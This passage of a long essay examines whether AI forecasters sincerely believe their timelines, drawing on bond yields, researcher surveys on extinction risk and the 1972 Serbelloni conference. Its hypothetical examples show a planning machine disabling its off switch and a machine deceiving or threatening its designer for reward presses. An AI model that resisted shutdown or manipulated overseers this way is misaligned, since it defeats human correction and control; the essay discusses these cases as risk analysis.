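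The emails are also a skewed sample. Lawyers on both sides chose them to win an argument about a charity's structure and had no particular reason to look for candid doubts about timelines, so a founder who privately thought AGI was 40 years off might have left no trace in them. Still, the published emails show that at least some of the founders talked to each other as if AGI might be near and dangerous, years before OpenAI had anything to sell.

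### Saving, work and holdings

The most quoted example of a forecaster making a costly choice is Nate Soares, who does not save for retirement. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told *The Atlantic*, a quotation Tangermann repeats in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. This anecdote is weak evidence about people who make similar forecasts but work on something else, because Soares already works on AI risk full-time.

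Other accounts are more mixed. One person whose expected date for powerful AI moved about 20 years closer within a few months wrote online that they were still saving for retirement, but also spending more freely and moving into an AI career. This is also an anecdote, and good surveys of how believers save are hard to find. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that a Business Insider newsletter asked its readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. Of the roughly 200 who replied, 6% said they would let AI take care of their retirement. These readers chose to answer, and nobody asked them when they expected human-level AI.

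The question came up because Musk had said that saving for retirement "won't matter" in a world of AI abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Musk is one of the richest people alive and will be comfortable in old age whatever happens, so for him the advice is almost pure cheap talk. A listener who followed it and was unlucky could end up poor.

Saving would be a hard test to interpret even with good data, because a sincere believer might save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human labor, wages disappear, and each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth at the time. A short timeline might therefore lead one person to empty a pension account and another to add to one.

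Job changes are easier to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' equity. Marketing cannot explain a choice like his. But most people who share such views and stay in their jobs are harder to find than those who resign publicly.

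Investments support the same conclusion about timelines, and they involve much larger sums. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and then started a hedge fund built around AI. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the fund was facing steep losses, in a story that a reader linked to at Econbrowser (2026). The losses suggest that the fund had put money at risk on AI, though a manager also risks clients' money and earns fees on it.

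The same reasoning applies to the industry as a whole. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist observes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution is coming soon. Sarma and colleagues also treat where capital goes as one source of information about timelines, alongside surveys and prediction markets.

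Investing $10 billion in data centers can be strong evidence that someone believes powerful AI is imminent, but none of that money goes to safety. Data centers can also be profitable if AI merely becomes a very good product, so the investor need not expect human-level AI. The spending is the strongest evidence of belief in a very short timeline when only such a timeline could make it profitable, but outsiders rarely know enough about a company's plans to tell.

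### What bond prices can show

Interest rates offer a test of what investors in general believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expect transformative AI soon have less reason to save, because an extra dollar in the future will be worth much less to them if AI makes them vastly richer, and nothing if it kills them. Lenders who expect either outcome should demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Yet those rates were low on loans of 30 to 50 years. Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

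The usual formula behind this argument, leaving out uncertainty, is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × growth rate)

If people discount the future by 1% a year and their dislike of uneven consumption has a coefficient of 1, economic growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of about 30% a year, Halperin's benchmark for transformative AI, would imply a rate of about 31%. A yearly risk of extinction raises the rate by roughly the size of the risk.

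When Halperin gave his interview in March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what the formula would give for explosive growth. He cautioned that even 5% growth, faster than in the boom of the late 1990s, would be hard to detect from interest rates, so the argument mainly rules out investors expecting an extreme change soon.

A simple calculation makes the limits clearer. Suppose a 30-year bond would pay a real interest rate of 2% without AI, but there is some chance that, before it pays out, AI either kills everyone or makes them so rich that an extra dollar is worth nothing to them.

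| Chance of either outcome within 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

A rate of 2.75% would be about right if investors gave these outcomes a 20% chance, or if they had never thought about AI and the rate without it were 2.75%. Nobody knows the rate without AI to within half a percentage point, so the test can't distinguish investors who ignore AI from investors who see a 20% chance of the end of the world. The test is much better evidence that investors don't put the chance at 90%.

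Trading on extinction has another problem. A trader who bets on higher interest rates benefits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings. Someone could be convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2035 and still expect no profit from betting in the bond market.

Real rates have risen further since Halperin spoke. In August 2026, a US auction of 30-year inflation-protected bonds produced a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that term since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It reached 4% during the dot-com boom.

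Analysts disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent rise in long-term yields. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, and about 70% of that fifth (about 14% of the total) to hopes of higher productivity, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. When AI stocks fell sharply in early November, shorter-term yields fell too, but the rate investors expected for the decade starting ten years from now did not. This is evidence against the theory that AI companies' borrowing pushes up long-term yields. It is weaker evidence about AI timelines, because the sell-off was about permits and regulation for data centers, and investors can worry about those without changing their minds about AI in the 2040s.

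Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", looked more systematically for AI's influence on interest rates. They used four estimates of the natural real rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in the estimates over the three-day windows around major AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, whereas they should have gone up if news of AI progress were driving the rise since 2020.

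Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had found a change in the same surprising direction. They studied 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier. Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change around the other 13. The result for the 17 is fairly robust over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but over 30 days it is no longer significant on one of their two main statistical tests after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

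Investors who thought AGI was pure marketing would have had no reason to buy government bonds when it seemed to get closer. So these results count against the idea that markets ignore AI, but they also undermine the rule that higher rates mean shorter timelines. Several explanations are available:

- A newer model by Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents, has the safe interest rate falling to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In models of this type, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer.
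- Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.
- Investors may have lowered their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, or of future growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release would have cut expected yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points.

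Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. None of the explanations above easily accounts for this result.

The bond market has a more basic limitation as a test of sincerity, because it reflects the beliefs of lenders. If Sutskever says he expects AGI in six years and pension funds don't expect it, bond prices will reflect the pension funds' view, whether or not he means it. Low rates in 2023 are what one would see if the forecasters were lying, if they were sincere but wrong, or if they were right but investors dismissed their claims as cheap talk.

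### The 2023 statement and other letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at first, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

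The statement gave no date for dangerous AI and did not commit its signers to any action. This was partly deliberate, because the organizers wanted experts to discover how many others shared their concern, and people with different views could all sign a short text. Cheap talk can work well for this purpose, since researchers who want to know what their colleagues think have little reason to mislead each other. It works less well for judging a chief executive. A chief executive who warns of extinction may invite regulation that could hurt the company, but also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

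The signatories acted very differently afterward. Bengio moved his research to safety, chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs. Hinton had already left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Sutskever co-led a new safety team at OpenAI, which never received all the computing power it was promised, and left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence and make it safe. Altman kept expanding OpenAI, which was worth $852 billion by the end of the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

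We can't infer from these famous cases what the typical signatory did. They do show that signing predicted little about what a person would do, since Bengio and Altman signed the same one-sentence statement. A letter with a specific demand can be more revealing. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Earlier that month he had incorporated xAI, a company that would train such systems. Employees who sign a letter that could slow their own company, as many did in July 2026, at least risk annoying their employer.

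### Sincere belief and faster building

Musk seems to have believed his own warnings. He expressed the same fear in emails from 2016, long before xAI existed, and those emails suggest that he cared at least as much about who built AGI as about whether anyone did. Altman reasoned the same way in his 2015 email. Someone who thinks that AGI is coming anyway, and that the wrong people are ahead, can be sincere about the danger and respond by building faster.

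Suppose a lab thinks AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if its rival built it first, and a 10% risk if the lab did. The lab has a 30% chance of getting there first, so the total risk is 17%. It could spend $1 billion on capabilities work to raise its chance of winning to 50%, or on safety work to cut the risk from its own AGI to 6%.

- Capabilities work: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%
- Safety work: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 6% = 15.8%

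With these invented numbers, a lab that cares only about preventing catastrophe would spend the whole billion on going faster. An outsider who judged the lab's beliefs by its safety spending would wrongly conclude that it didn't believe what it said.

The result depends on whether the lab thinks it is safer than its rival. If its AGI would be just as risky as the rival's, winning the race would prevent nothing, and safety work would be the only useful way to spend the money. If the extra spending also made both labs hurry, adding three percentage points to the risk from each, the total would rise to 18%, which is worse than doing nothing. The people estimating these numbers are usually the ones who would own the winning company. They can sincerely believe the forecast and still be badly placed to judge whether they are the safer builders.

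## Expecting powerful AI without expecting danger: the surveys

Many researchers expect powerful AI but see little danger in it, unlike labs that race because they fear their rivals. These researchers can work on other things without contradicting their beliefs. Surveys since 1972 give some idea of how many think this way. Other respondents, a large minority and on some questions about half, report a serious risk of catastrophe, but only a small share of the field works on preventing one.

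### The 1972 poll

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) contains the earliest known survey of researchers on human-level AI. Donald Michie, who headed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, reported results from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself. Working from archives, Powell (2023) found in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that the questionnaire was Michie's own and that he had first tried it on colleagues at a small conference that June.

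Michie printed the timelines only as a graph, and later writers disagree about the numbers. Müller and Bostrom read the graph as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. If so, 18 of 62, or 29%, expected human-level machines within 20 years.

Muehlhauser took his figures of 27%, 32% and 42% from a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). These percentages fit 60 answers split 16, 19 and 25, and the 19 and 25 match the graph. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counts 63 respondents. Michie's own figure of 67 is the number of people polled, so a few probably skipped the question. The 20-year share was therefore about 27% to 29%, and the 17% in Müller and Bostrom is almost certainly a misreading.

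The median answer was 50 years. Grace points out that this was longer than in almost all later surveys. But the form seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

Michie reports the answers about danger in a single sentence. About half of those who answered called the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it wither.

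In 1972 roughly half of those who answered thought takeover was a real risk, which makes it hard to believe that nobody in the field had considered it. We can't tell whether the people with short timelines were the worried ones. About 58% expected human-level machines within 50 years. If exactly half of the same people saw at least a substantial risk, then between 8% and 50% of respondents held both views. Of those who expected such machines within 20 years, there may have been none who saw a substantial risk.

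### From 2006 to 2013

By 2006 most of the field no longer expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. That year a conference at Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that launched AI, and the organizers polled the audience, which included veterans of the original meeting and graduate students on military research grants. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. The organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years, another 41% said never, and 19% chose a date within 50 years, about a third of the share in 1972.

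Three years later the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" (quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy 2021).

For the next survey, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked respondents both when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and how it would affect humanity in the long run.

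| Group | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance | Average chance of an extremely good outcome | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on general AI and its impacts | 65% | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 20% | 8% |

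The group with the shortest timelines also expected the most danger, by a wide margin. This is one of the few published comparisons, and it suggests that the two beliefs can go together. But many in that group had just attended a conference Müller and Bostrom had organized on the risks of general AI, so an interest in the subject could explain both answers. The most-cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe at 8%. Their median date of 2050 was earlier than most of the Dartmouth audience had expected seven years before, but it was for a less demanding kind of machine. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so these figures are rough.

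### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which the researchers wrote to authors from six venues and offered most of them $50 to take part.

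| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Want society to prioritize safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

The date in the table is for machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The date also depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw an even chance of such machines, and the other half gave the chance by set years. The even chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

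An "extremely bad" outcome meant something like human extinction. Three other questions in 2023, each put to different people, asked about extinction more directly:

- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%.
- The chance that this happens within 100 years had a median of 5% and an average of 14.4%.
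- The chance that it happens because people can't control advanced AI systems had a median of 10% and an average of 19.4%.

The last of these answers is inconsistent with the first. Any extinction that results from losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more likely. The 2022 survey had the same problem. Perhaps the mention of losing control gave people a concrete story to imagine.

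Other people's estimates vary far more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of unlikely events. AI researchers' estimates may vary less, but a figure of 5% or 10% is best read as "unlikely, but too likely to dismiss".

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

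Support for safety research is also weaker evidence of fear than it seems, because respondents could want much more of it without ever thinking about takeover. The survey's definition included policy research and research to make algorithms easier to interpret, as well as long-term existential risk. Respondents also had many other worries that might have led them to support such research. For example, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

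The response rate was 15%, and worried researchers could have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to prevent this, and their checks found no large bias. The bias could also run the other way, because such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, as Sarma and colleagues note.

Self-selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper about a debate at Harvard, reports how the audience answered a version of the extinction question beforehand.

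The median answer in that 2026 paper fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who speak out publicly are also a selected group. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such a view is news partly because the typical researcher holds it less strongly.

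Newer surveys suggest that concern has grown, though they ask different questions. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The 2023 figures on extinction remain a standard benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used them in November to judge the answers of 241 language models.

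### Do short timelines go with concern?

The ideal survey would show whether the people who expect human-level AI soonest also see the most danger, and whether either belief predicts what they work on. Grace and colleagues compare answers by region, workplace and experience, but they don't compare each person's timeline with that person's estimate of risk. Their results still allow some indirect tests.

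The most useful test of whether shorter timelines made researchers more afraid is to compare the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two, and the expected date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier. But the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. The average answer to the main extinction question hardly changed. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

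Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the expected date of human-level AI moved by only a year, while the share of researchers who wanted safety research prioritized more rose by 21 percentage points. Their change of mind about safety therefore didn't come from a sense that human-level AI was closer.

Regional differences suggest a weak link between expecting powerful AI soon and expecting danger. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the others, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. They also gave a higher median chance to extremely good outcomes. Expecting powerful AI sooner may simply lead people to think both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are more likely.

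Respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines seem somewhat more concerned, but the paper's evidence for this is partly faulty. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In another, the median answer is 5% for both groups. The tables contradict each other, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%. The result on extinction is more believable. The median was 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less, though this may only mean that worried people think about the subject more.

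In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central idea in the case for such risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks down some of the survey's answers by career, but those answers are about when people should build human-level AI, not when the experts expect it.

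### Why powerful AI might be harmless

Researchers who expect powerful AI but see little danger have reasons for their view, and many think the people who worry are confused. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yampolskiy, in turn, lists ignorance of the safety literature among the causes of skepticism. He also blames conflicts of interest, but a researcher with a salary at stake can still have a good argument.

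One common argument is that machines have only the goals people give them. In Yampolskiy's list of objections, the modern version is that machines won't have drives for self-preservation and control unless somebody programs them in. Arthur Samuel said much the same to Norbert Wiener in 1960.

The reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on and gain resources. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%. A machine that ranks plans only by how likely they are to finish the task will therefore choose to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

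This refutes the claim that someone has to program in self-preservation, but it doesn't show that dangerous machines are likely. The example assumes a machine that makes plans, knows about its off switch and has no other goal that counts against disabling it. A program that answers a question and stops is not such a machine. The 111 experts divided along the same line, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent.

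In 2023, respondents rated the chance that at least some advanced systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. So a typical respondent could accept the logic of the example and still doubt that anyone would build such a machine.

Another argument is that people will fix faults as they appear, as engineers usually do. This is a sensible expectation if AI improves gradually and its early failures are small. The median respondent in 2023 expected gradual change, giving only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

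The reply is that repair works only if people notice a fault, survive it and can still change the machine afterward. Respondents' other answers give some reason to doubt that people would notice. Only 20% thought users in 2028 would more likely than not be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and 69% thought systems in 2043 would probably often behave in ways that surprise people. If a machine resisted correction, people could not change it afterward.

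A 10% chance of very rapid change is far too high to ignore when the harm from being wrong may be permanent. This is a better reason to prepare than Yampolskiy's, which is that preparing for the worst case is prudent even if AI improves slowly. Every technology has a worst case, and nobody can prepare for all of them.

People argue that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks because it might cure diseases and end poverty, and people would die if it were delayed. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert on one large panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

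This may be a good argument for building AI, but it is a poor one against safety work. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of bringing enormous benefits and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Someone might reasonably accept that gamble if the only alternative were never to build it. They would still want to reduce the 5%, and the better the future they expected, the more they would lose in a catastrophe. The argument counts against safety work only where that work causes delay, and then the question is how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Many researchers seem to accept this distinction, since in 2023 twice as many wanted safety prioritized more as preferred slower progress.

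None of these replies shows that the risk is large. Yampolskiy overstates his case when he describes people who reject the risk as going against a scientific consensus. The surveys show broad agreement that the risk deserves attention, but wide disagreement about its size. Someone who has weighed the arguments and puts the risk close to zero can choose not to work on safety without contradicting their beliefs.

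### How many see serious risk and work on something else

In 2023, about 42% of respondents gave less than a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of them had little reason to change what they worked on, although even a 3% chance, taken literally, is a terrible risk.

People who report a serious risk but work on something else are harder to explain. Nobody has counted them, but the data allow a rough estimate. Between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome. The estimate has to exclude those who already worked on safety. One estimate put the whole field at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, which would be 2% of the 18,459 researchers who received the survey invitation. A more generous figure is 8%, the share of papers at leading conferences in 2026 that were about safety.

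| What counts as seeing serious risk | Share of respondents | Share after subtracting safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome | 38% to 51% | 30% to 49% |
| Calling alignment one of the field's most important problems | 13% | 5% to 11% |

The second row is a stricter test, because choosing the top answer on a five-point scale is still easy but is harder to do by accident than typing "10" into a box. Alignment here means the problem of getting machines to do what people want rather than exactly what they ask for.

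If the people who did not respond held similar views, these shares represent between 900 and 9,000 researchers. Even if none of the nonrespondents saw a serious risk, about 1,000 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is more than twice the number of full-time safety researchers at the time.

Only some of these people also had short timelines. If half of them expected human-level AI within about 25 years, the figure in the first row would fall to between 15% and 25%, but half is a guess. The field also wouldn't need everyone who sees a 10% risk to work on safety. It might need a tenth of its researchers to do so, and the rest could reasonably continue with other work.

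The group includes people at the companies that build the most powerful systems. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post Zeteo reproduced, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. His account doesn't show how common such views are across the field, but it suggests that some people understate their concern in public.

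Many researchers who see a serious risk may have worked on something else because they doubted that safety research was the better use of their time. In 2023, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today, and in 2016 only 8% had thought so. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still choose other research because they expect it to achieve more now.

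## "Too early to act": from the 1972 Serbelloni conference to the 2010s

The opinion that AI safety matters but can wait is much older than the surveys that recorded it. In June 1972, ten men met for five days beside Lake Como in Italy, listed ways machine intelligence might harm people, and signed a conclusion that didn't commit any of them to do anything about those harms.

### Ten men at Lake Como

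Donald Michie, who published the 1972 poll of computer scientists, organized the conference. Powell, drawing on the Rockefeller Foundation's archive and Michie's papers, found that Michie and the foundation had corresponded about it since August 1970. In April 1971 Michie wanted the title to refer to the "social responsibility" of the machine intelligence researcher. His summary mentioned only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's pride in their own intellect.

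By the time the group met at the Villa Serbelloni, the foundation's conference center, the title had become *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the agenda included good applications as well as bad ones. The original title's reference to responsibility had raised the question of what researchers should do differently. The new title was easier on the participants because they could discuss implications without having to do anything.

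Michie had written little on the subject himself. To win the foundation's support, he sent it a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped Michie found his department at Edinburgh. Gregory thought the most important questions might be about "the ethics of responsibility", and that measuring outcomes could not settle them. But Gregory did not attend, and Michie gave the participants the same forecasting questionnaire on the first and last days.

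Nine of the ten conferees had a background in machine intelligence. They included John McCarthy, who had organized the Dartmouth conference, and researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference, but William Olson, who ran the villa, grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees". The record of the discussions doesn't show what she contributed. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

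Even without them, the group came up with a good list of dangers. The computer scientist Cordell Green wrote an outline of the topics, which included:

- people losing their freedom as they hand decisions over to machines;
- people losing control because they can't understand complex systems;
- automatic networks that run cities without regard for human values;
- tools for "political megalomaniacs", or for a democratic majority that wants to spy on people and coerce them;
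- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

They also suggested some responses, such as having governments monitor access to large databases. To guard against loss of control, the outline proposed research on "program-understanding-programs", which presumably meant software that would help people follow what other software was doing. Any of the computer scientists present could have started on this research when they got home.

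The conclusion they all signed was much more cautious. They agreed that important social consequences of computer science and automation were already visible, but wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". They didn't recommend any action or promise further work.

Michie kept trying. He asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study by the same group, with expert witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted the conference had treated superficially. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea among the others. Michie then tried to hold another meeting in Spetsai, Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and invited an Oxford historian and Shirley Williams, a British government minister. All three attempts failed because he couldn't find enough money or participants. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad,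 and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course on it.

Others briefly shared his interest. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) describes a "timely burst of attention" at that year's international AI conference, which gave three sessions to the funding, applications and impact of AI. Firschein and colleagues presented their forecasting study there. They called machines "still remote" from human thought but considered it increasingly important to understand their effects on society. Michie later made their paper the only preliminary reading for his course. His trouble filling a meeting the following year suggests that the interest was shallow.

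Most of the Serbelloni group accepted that AI might be dangerous but didn't think useful work was possible yet. Michie thought it was, but he lacked money and colleagues.

### McCarthy's letter

On April 21, 1972, McCarthy sent Michie eleven numbered points, which he described as the line he would take at the Serbelloni conference. The letter is on Stanford computer science department letterhead, so Powell is wrong to place McCarthy at MIT, which he had left years earlier.

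McCarthy began the letter by saying that it was probably possible to make computer programs more intelligent than people in every way. He said nobody knew how long this would take, because it depended on fundamental discoveries, perhaps by another Newton or Einstein. It might take five hundred years, "but it may be only five years". McCarthy often repeated this range. When Muehlhauser looked for its origin, the earliest source he found was a 1977 article, in which McCarthy wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The letter shows that McCarthy was already using the range five years earlier.

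McCarthy had once been more hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, said that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years can imply quite a high chance that AI will arrive soon, even though it sounds like a refusal to forecast. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive between five and 50 years from now as between 50 and 500, and spreads the chance in the same proportional way within each period. They would then give it a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years and about a 30% chance within 20. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chances are only 9% and 3%. McCarthy didn't say which he meant, but the first reading gives people a good reason to start preparing, and a much stronger one than the second.

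He expected a machine as intelligent as a person to become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers, so he thought the science-fiction picture of robots and people as equal partners was quite unlikely. He thought it equally unlikely that robots would come to want freedom or power, because someone would have to deliberately program human motives into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have machines tell us how to achieve our goals within limits that we set.

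Four points later he described a machine that seeks power without anyone having programmed it to. He favored building AI by first understanding the nature of intelligence and then writing programs based on that understanding. The alternative was to build a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements, which he thought might be dangerous. If such a machine's task was to get its designer to press a reward button, it might find that "controlling him" was easier than "catering to his whims".

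Suppose, for example, that the designer presses the button ten times a day when the machine does good work, but the machine could get 1,000 presses a day by deceiving or threatening the designer. A machine that picks whichever plan earns the most presses will deceive or threaten the designer. Researchers later called this instrumental convergence. McCarthy wrote one sentence about it and added, correctly, that existing efforts were "too primitive to be dangerous".

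McCarthy then concluded that policy for human-level AI could wait. He expected that by the time people understood intelligence well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the effects of different policies. They could also ask the machine about policy, and he thought this should be one of their first questions. He therefore doubted whether to go to Italy at all, writing that "we may just waste each other's time."

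This reasoning works only for the kind of AI that McCarthy wanted to build. If people have to understand intelligence before they can produce it, they will get the knowledge they need for safety in time. But, as Powell notes, researchers later largely gave up McCarthy's approach in favor of neural networks, which learn from data. People can build very capable neural networks without knowing in detail how they work, which is much closer to the method McCarthy had called dangerous. The plan to ask the machine for advice has the same weakness, because a machine that has learned to control its designer can't be trusted to advise people on how to control it.

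### Was "too early" an excuse?

Powell calls the participants' claim that 1972 was too early to speculate "disingenuous". She argues that the threat to their funding and their political assumptions about the future were what really motivated them.

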